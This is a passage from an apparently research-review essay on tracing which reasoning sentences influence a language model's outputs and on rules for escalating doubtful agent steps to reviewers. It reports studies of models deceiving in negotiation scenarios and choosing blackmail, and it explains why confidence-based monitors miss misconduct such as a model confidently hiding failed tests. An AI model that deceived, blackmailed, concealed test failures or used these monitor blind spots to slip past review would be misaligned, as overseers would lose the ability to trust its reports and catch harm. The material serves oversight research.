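Some influences don't act through any single sentence. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They found 40 questions where the hint raised the share of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, cut the text off at each sentence in turn, and sampled 100 continuations from each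 cut.

The more of the text they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, even though it could no longer see the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually. In slides for ICLR 2026, Macar and colleagues state that there was no single pivot point.

The rise alone is weak evidence, because the texts were chosen for ending in the hinted answer, and any text chosen that way will lead to its own answer more often as it nears its end. The gradual shape of the rise is more informative. So is the finding that, across the whole collection of texts, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The hint seems to have made the model less likely to reconsider, an effect that can't be seen in any single sentence.

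Gradual influence is a problem for any method that inspects only a few points in a text. Suppose the share of hinted answers rises from 20% to 80% in equal steps over 60 sentences. Each sentence adds one percentage point, so a reviewer who examines five sentences accounts for five of the 60 percentage points. When the share is near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change would require about 39,000 continuations from before the sentence and as many from after it. The variance identity does not rule out such a gradual rise, because it applies to a model continuing its own text, and here the model wrote the text with the hint but continued it without the hint.

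Du and colleagues left a similar cue in the prompt while they resampled. On 100 questions about moral judgement, 58% of the ordinary reasoning texts contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% of those written with the cue. In most cases the cue had settled the answer before the reasoning began. A reviewer who looked only for influential sentences in the reasoning would find none in those cases and might wrongly conclude that nothing had influenced the model.

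Gradual change also occurs without hints. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model reasoned to a wrong mathematical answer, the probability of that answer rose gradually in 59% of cases. In 24%, the rise was sudden, with a single step accounting for at least half of it. Sudden rises were more common with reasoning mode off, occurring in 48% to 56% of wrong answers across three model sizes.

Pooling small influences over many texts can reveal a bias that recurs across decisions, but it can't explain a single decision. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants. They generated 500 reasoning texts for each version of each résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the chance of a yes for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Many smaller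 effects look like noise. For example, the uninformative sentence "The candidate is John Smith" appeared to lower the chance by 2.6 points for one résumé and raise it by 1.5 for another.

### How often deception has a turning point

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, measured how often a sharp change in the chance of deception precedes the deception itself. They placed four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception, including a card game, a car sale and a salary negotiation, where software could check whether each outcome was deceptive. They defined a *commitment juncture* as a sentence that changes the chance of deception by more than 30 percentage points. They estimated that chance from 50 continuations of each prefix.

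| Model | Deceptive texts with a sharp rise | Honest texts with a sharp fall |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

For three of the four models, most deceptive texts had no such turn. Some of these texts may have been likely to end in deception from the start, rather than becoming so gradually. If GPT-OSS-20B was already likely to deceive at the start, the probability of deception had little room to rise 30 points in its deceptive texts, but had to fall a long way in its honest ones. If R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was unlikely to deceive at the start, that would explain its figures.

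To save compute, Merrill and Srivastava tested only about 14 or 15 prefixes per text. They chose these with a binary search followed by closer tests around the largest rise. Like Pivotal Token Search, this method can miss changes that reverse between the tested points, so the true share of texts with a sharp turn could be somewhat higher.

### Sentences that the model would not have written

A simpler experiment is to write a sentence by hand, insert it into the reasoning and see whether the outcome changes. Macar and colleagues compared this with *on-policy* replacements, which the model itself generates at the same point. They sampled many candidates and kept those expressing an intended idea, such as doubt or an ethical concern. They also tried sentences from other models and from the same model's other texts.

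On-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail and whistleblowing much more than the other insertions did, and eliminated the behaviour in some cases. The effects of the other insertions clustered near zero. The table shows what happened immediately after the insertion.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
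|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| From the same model's other texts | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored handwritten sentences about twice as often as on-policy ones. For example, it continued with the same plan after "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could lead an investigator to conclude wrongly that doubt has no effect on the decision. On-policy doubt tends to be about the idea under discussion, as when the model describes its own theory about a passcode as speculative. On-policy sentences may therefore have more effect partly because they are more specific.

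The model changed its plan almost as often after handwritten sentences about blackmail, so immediate reactions explain only part of the difference in outcomes. It may have returned to its original plan later. The model ignored handwritten sentences least often in mathematics, so the warning about artificial edits doesn't apply equally to every task.

Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to token probabilities and had it write insertions. The insertions still had less effect than on-policy sentences. A sentence can evidently consist of fairly probable tokens and still be one the model would not have written there.

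### Whether readers can find the important sentences

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentence in a model's reasoning influenced a later one. They deleted earlier sentences one at a time and recorded whether this changed the meaning of the later sentence the model wrote. For each of 50 questions, 80 people chose the influential sentence from four options. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions.

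This is weaker evidence against human reviewers than it seems. In one question, the model wrote that each sprint was 60 metres, and the correct choice was an earlier remark about breaking the problem down. Deleting that remark changed what the model wrote next, but a reader could reasonably say that the distance came from another sentence, which had already stated it. The test also used easy arithmetic problems and didn't measure influence on the final answer.

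People did much better in Merrill and Srivastava's study. The majority predicted deception in 26.1% of cases when the excerpt stopped just before a commitment juncture, and in 78.7% when it included the juncture. In another task, people marked the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. They saw no clear decision in 34.2% of responses, but when they chose a sentence, the majority choice matched the measured juncture 96.8% of the time. All the excerpts in the prediction task came from texts that ended in deception, so the study doesn't measure how often people would wrongly predict deception from an honest model.

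Du and colleagues asked language models to judge which steps were consequential. Only 1.8% of steps were in one test set. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task did better on incorrect solutions. Among the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in incorrect solutions, but only 8% to 16% were in correct ones. The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better.

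In one solution, two sentences began with "Alternatively" and suggested looking for an error. The general suggestion had no effect, but the one that questioned the coordinates of a particular point raised the chance of the eventual answer from 52% to 94%. The wording gives some clue, but a reader would have to know that the coordinates were wrong to see how much the sentence mattered.

None of these studies tests whether the influential sentences contained improbable tokens. Two findings give some reason to expect uncertainty near the start of these sentences. Bogdan and colleagues found that planning and uncertainty sentences had especially varied replacements, and Papamichalis and Ruane traced much of the entropy in reasoning texts to connectives such as "Wait". But the presence of an improbable token would be a poor way to identify influential sentences. In *Cliff Tokens*, 3% to 5% of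 tokens were not the model's top choice. If such tokens were spread evenly, 60% to 76% of 29-token sentences would contain at least one.

The studies also don't test whether showing influential sentences to reviewers improves detection. In a direct test, reviewers would read a mixture of harmful and harmless records with some sentences highlighted. Those sentences would be chosen by resampling for one group, by token probability for another and at random for a third. Researchers would then compare how much harm each group missed and how many false alarms it raised.

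## Passing doubtful steps to a person or a stronger model

Nobody can review every step, so a system that can *escalate* a step, meaning pass it to a person or a stronger model, needs a rule for when to do so. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, derive one from two costs. A mistake costs c_w if the model acts and is wrong, and a review costs c_r whether or not the model was right. If the model is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Escalation therefore pays when

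(1 − p) × c_w > c_r, or p < 1 − c_r/c_w

Suppose an error costs $100 and a review costs $5. Escalating saves money on average whenever the model is less than 95% likely to be right. At 90%, acting without review costs $10 on average, twice the cost of a review. At 97%, it costs $3, so the model should go ahead.

This version assumes the reviewer never makes mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the threshold becomes q − c_r/c_w. A reviewer who is right 98% of the time lowers it from 95% to 93%.

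The p in the rule is the chance that a step is right, which is different from the probability the model gave a token. In the earlier estimate for Qwen3-8B, only 1.4% of the tokens that were not the model's top choice were cliffs. Even if every cliff led to a failure, having a person check every token that wasn't the top choice would be worthwhile only if preventing one failure were worth more than 70 reviews.

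### What overconfidence does to the rule

Now suppose the model reports 97% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. The rule puts the expected cost of acting at 3, so the step goes unreviewed, but the true expected cost is 10. Over 1,000 such steps, the errors would cost about 10,000, while reviewing every step would cost 5,000.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in a model's confidence shifts its effective threshold for escalating by the same amount. If the threshold is 95%, a model that overstates its chance of being right by 7 percentage points escalates only when its true chance is below 88%. Underconfidence does less harm in this example, because an unnecessary review wastes at most 5 units and a missed one can waste up to 95.

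If past records show that steps marked 97% were right only 90% of the time, the software can use 90% instead. This correction, called *calibration*, can't distinguish between steps marked with the same probability. Suppose half of the steps marked 97% are right 99% of the time and the other half 81%. Calibration gives all of them 90%, so the rule sends them all for review at a cost of 5 each. A signal that separated the two groups would reduce the average cost to 3.

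DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice themselves, using recorded decisions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Here, the choice to escalate applies to a whole decision. The model makes a prediction, then sees it again and chooses whether to act on it or escalate. Each prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. A model's implicit threshold is the stated accuracy at which it escalated half the time, estimated from a fitted line. The last column below converts this threshold into the cost ratio that would justify it.

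| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even with perfect accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't state any costs. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious system without changing any instructions.

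When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the models escalated as if they were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. This measure is indirect because it counts every change in escalation as the result of a change in confidence.

If an error is four times as bad as a review, a model should ask for a review when it is less than 75% sure of being right. Telling the models this ratio helped mainly when they also reasoned at length. Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice 62.0% of the time at first, 63.9% when told the ratio, and 78.8% when it also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both changes.

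Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation raised its score to between 98% and 100%, even on a type of decision it had not trained on. But the calculation needs a reliable estimate of the model's chance of being right, which the prompt had supplied. When the prompt left it out, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

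### Token signals as evidence of failure

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, tries to estimate that probability from entropy and similar signals. While a small model writes an answer, software keeps a running estimate, B, of the model's chance of success. The software checks at every token whether to call a larger model, but when it does, it hands over the whole task along with the text so far.

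The method treats entropy as raw evidence. Records of earlier answers show how common each signal value e is in answers that turn out right, f₁(e), and in answers that turn out wrong, f₀(e). After t tokens,

log(Bₜ/(1 − Bₜ)) = log(B₀/(1 − B₀)) + Σ log(f₁(eₛ)/f₀(eₛ))

If a certain entropy reading is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, seeing it halves the odds of success, so an 80% estimate falls to 67%.

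The formula assumes that, given the outcome, the signals at different tokens are independent. This doesn't hold for real answers, because with independent signals one could predict almost with certainty whether a long enough answer was going to be right. Shaikh tested a simpler version on 257 programming tasks, predicting success from running averages of entropy, log-probability and the gap between the top two tokens. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. For part of the time in between, wrong answers had slightly lower entropy than right ones.

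The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the large one, with 7 billion, solved 80.9%. Tasks were passed to the large model when the estimate fell below 50%. This happened on 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and raised accuracy to 74.7%. Passing on a random 37% would give about 69%, so using the estimate to choose them added between 5 and 6 percentage points.

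Waiting for complete answers before choosing which to escalate reached similar accuracy but used 43% more tokens. Shaikh also reports that early escalation used about as many tokens as the small model alone. That comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although each token from the large model takes several times as much computation.

Shaikh also proves that, at the threshold where acting and escalating have the same expected loss, the expected loss from a bad estimate is at most the loss from a mistake times the average size of the estimation error. In the example above, the estimate was off by 7 points, so the limit was 7, and the actual loss was 5. In a simulation, giving 30% of the failing cases the signals of successful ones lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell from 47% to 37%, when more escalation was needed.

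### Likely to fail, but hard to help

The larger model in that experiment solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed. Passing on the other 43 was a waste. The rule should therefore depend on how much the helper adds, and escalation pays when

(q − p) × c_w > c_r

where q is now the helper's chance of success on that particular step. With the same costs as before, a step at which the model succeeds 10% of the time and the helper 12% is not worth passing on, because the gain is worth 2 and the review costs 5. A step at which they succeed 60% and 90% of the time is worth passing on, although the model is far less likely to fail there.

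Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this gain directly in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They considered help at the level of agent steps, each made up of some reasoning, an action and its result. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents on three benchmarks, which covered simulated apps, household tasks and online shopping. At every step but the last, they replayed the run, inserted one of four kinds of help (a prompt to reflect, a critique, an action written by a stronger model, or advice drawn from past failures) and let the agent finish. This produced about 82,000 continuations.

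On the app tasks, 14 uncertainty scores combined identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but the scores were much worse at showing where to help. Within a failed run, the best single score had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of advice at each step. The scores that best detected failure were also not the ones that best located the steps where advice helped. Finding the first error didn't show where to help either, because in runs that could be rescued it usually came in the last third, while help did the most good in the middle.

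Noise must explain part of why that correlation is weak. Judging by the number of continuations, each step seems to have been continued only once with each kind of help, and even a perfect score would correlate poorly with a single success or failure. Help also lowered the scores of runs that had succeeded without it, by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other. But a run chosen because it succeeded can only do the same or worse when repeated, so part of this drop would appear even without help.

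Li and colleagues then trained a monitor to predict the benefit of help from all the scores, and limited how often it could interrupt runs that would have succeeded anyway. The monitor raised results by 7.8 points on average across 12 settings. It was still the best method in 10 of them after they subtracted the effect of running the agent again. Intervening in every run lowered one agent's results by 9.9 points on the app tasks. The monitor's main drawback is that it needs a new set of repeated runs as training data for each combination of agent and task.

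### Handing over a computer

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies escalation to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A small open model starts each task, and Claude Opus 5 takes over if needed. One trigger for escalation applies to the whole task before any action, and the other checks each action afterwards.

Neither trigger uses token probabilities. The software compares the small model's hidden states with those from its earlier successes and failures, and escalates when they are closer to the failures. It sets the thresholds to escalate a chosen share of tasks, so they don't account for how serious errors are or how much effort reviews take.

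With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model, the system completed 73.66% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark at $0.41 each. Opus alone completed 72.90% at $0.51 each. Escalating the same share of tasks at random gave a completion rate of 61.72%. Across four small models, the system beat random escalation by 6.55 to 11.94 percentage points.

About half of the largest advantage appears to come from keeping the small model as an observer after the handover. It reads along every three steps, and if its hidden states look like failure, Opus has to reconsider its next action. Without the observer, success was 67.94%. The percentages imply 262 tasks, so the observer appears to have added 15 successes. Only five of these came from tasks where it intervened, and seven came from escalated tasks where it didn't, so much of its apparent benefit is probably variation between runs.

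Wang and colleagues also compared signals for two of the small models. For single actions, the best token-probability statistic had an AUROC of 0.488 for one model and 0.540 for the other, both close to guessing, while hidden states reached 0.609 and 0.575. Before the first action, token probabilities did better than hidden states for one of the models, 0.671 against 0.600. The evidence against token probabilities is therefore strongest for choosing individual actions, where an overseer would most like to use them.

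### What helps programmers review code

When the reviewer is a person, the trigger is often a highlight. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 30 programmers tried to correct three faulty programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and once with highlights on tokens that people were likely to edit. Both kinds of highlighting marked about the same amount of text.

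| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit. It often marked correct code, such as a new variable name, where many choices would have worked. Highlighting tokens likely to be edited made programmers faster than highlighting improbable tokens did, but the evidence that it made them faster than no highlighting did was borderline. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

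The edit highlights marked code that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same programs. No real tool would have those corrections, so the experiment shows that accurate highlights can help, but not that software can produce them for new code.

In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) collected programs by GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model and had stronger models make the smallest repair that passed the tests. They then trained a small network to predict which lines the repair would change. The network's AUROC was 0.76 on GPT-4o's code and 0.82 on Qwen's, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for the lowest token probability in the line.

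Most of this advantage disappeared on realistic code. When Gros and Devanbu trained the network only on other kinds of problems and tested it on functions from GitHub projects, it scored 0.66 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Qwen, compared with 0.63 and 0.58 for token probability. Some of the higher scores may come from recognizing which set of problems a program belongs to, because GPT-4o failed 76% of the GitHub tasks and only 15% of those in the easiest set.

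*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy but adjusts it for importance. The tool takes the most probable alternatives at each position and previews the line of code that each would produce. A second model rates how much each change would affect the program, and the tool gives important alternatives more weight. As a result, the tool no longer highlights a choice between variable names, but it can highlight a weak password function even if the model was confident in it. Clicking on a highlight shows the alternatives with short explanations.

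In a trial with 18 programmers, code written with this tool averaged 2.67 security flaws, compared with 3.89 for an ordinary assistant that offered up to five complete alternatives. The programmers spent about twice as long on each suggestion with it, 76 seconds instead of 36. The trial doesn't show whether the highlights, the alternatives or the explanations made the difference. The explanations probably mattered, because the programmers in the 2023 study found it unhelpful when a design listed alternative tokens without explaining them.

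Highlights can also create false confidence. Several programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they assumed unmarked code was correct, but highlights cannot mark missing lines. In one of the 2023 tasks, deleting the single highlighted character made the program pass all its tests, but it still failed in a case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight submitted this version. Programmers in the other groups made the error about as often, but those who made it with the highlight finished sooner.

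### A model can be certain about a harmful action

These triggers are meant to catch mistakes, which are actions that fail to achieve what the model was trying to do. They can miss misconduct, which is action the operator would forbid, because the model may carry it out competently and confidently. For example, a model that has learned to hide failed tests may give the words that do so a probability of 99.9%. Their surprisal is then about 0.001 bits, so a low-probability trigger would not flag them, and a second sample would almost always hide the failures too.

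Rare misconduct adds only slightly to a text's total surprisal. A token with probability P can raise the chance of any later outcome by a factor of at most 1/P. If a model does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, the tokens leading to it must have a combined surprisal of at least 10 bits. But at the branching factor of 1.23 reported earlier for two reasoning models, an ordinary text of 1,000 tokens has a total surprisal of about 300 bits, much of it from wording. The extra 10 bits would be noticeable only if they fell on one or two tokens.

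*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that entropy is harder to fake than wording. According to the paper, training can teach a model to sound confident, but the model can't give its tokens high probability and be wrong at the same time, because one computation produces both the tokens and their probabilities. That conclusion is too strong, since GPT-3.5 gave its wrong answer, Mia Sara, a probability near 1, and some of the failures in Shaikh's experiment had low entropy. Entropy may well be an accurate measure of how settled the model's next word is, but that word can still be false or harmful. The paper also concerns fabricated answers, and leaves open whether deliberate training could break the link between entropy and correctness.

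No study appears to have tested using low-probability tokens to trigger a review for misconduct. The closest is *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which measured token probability and entropy, averaged over whole responses, in models told to state falsehoods. Both averages changed under some of these instructions, but the direction depended on the model, so neither is a general sign of lying.

Finding misconduct therefore takes a separate judgement of what the action does. The blackmail experiments could trace the influence of individual sentences only because another model had first labelled which continuations were blackmail. The cost rule also gives a reason to ignore confidence when the stakes are high. If an error costs 10,000 and a review costs 5, escalation is worthwhile unless the model is more than 99.95% likely to be right, and none of the signals above is nearly that precise. It is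 safer to review every action of certain types, such as transferring money or deleting backups, however confident the model is.

### What to show the reviewer

To decide what to do at a flagged point, a reviewer needs more than a highlight. They first need to see the alternatives, grouped by what they would do. In the earlier example of the temporary folder, the reviewer would see two actions, deleting the files at 80% and keeping them at 20%, instead of five words. *TokenScope* (2026) does something similar for programs by linking uncertain tokens and discarded alternatives to the structure of the code. The list should also have room for options the model didn't consider. Many programmers who used HiLDe followed its suggestions to close part of a security hole involving links between files, but none closed it fully.

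The reviewer also needs to know what each alternative is likely to lead to. Running twenty continuations from each one would estimate its success rate with a standard error of at most about 11 percentage points, which is enough to tell 90% from 10% but not 60% from 50%. These continuations must run in a copy of the environment, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The reviewer should also see whether the proposed action is reversible. If the files can be restored from a backup at a cost of 20, that replaces the error cost of 100, and the threshold for review drops from 95% to 75%.

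Delay also makes review less worthwhile. If each minute of waiting counts as a loss of 1 and the reviewer takes ten minutes to respond, the total loss from a review rises from 5 to 15, and review is worthwhile only when the model is less than 85% likely to be right. The loss from waiting is smaller if the agent can do other work in the meantime.
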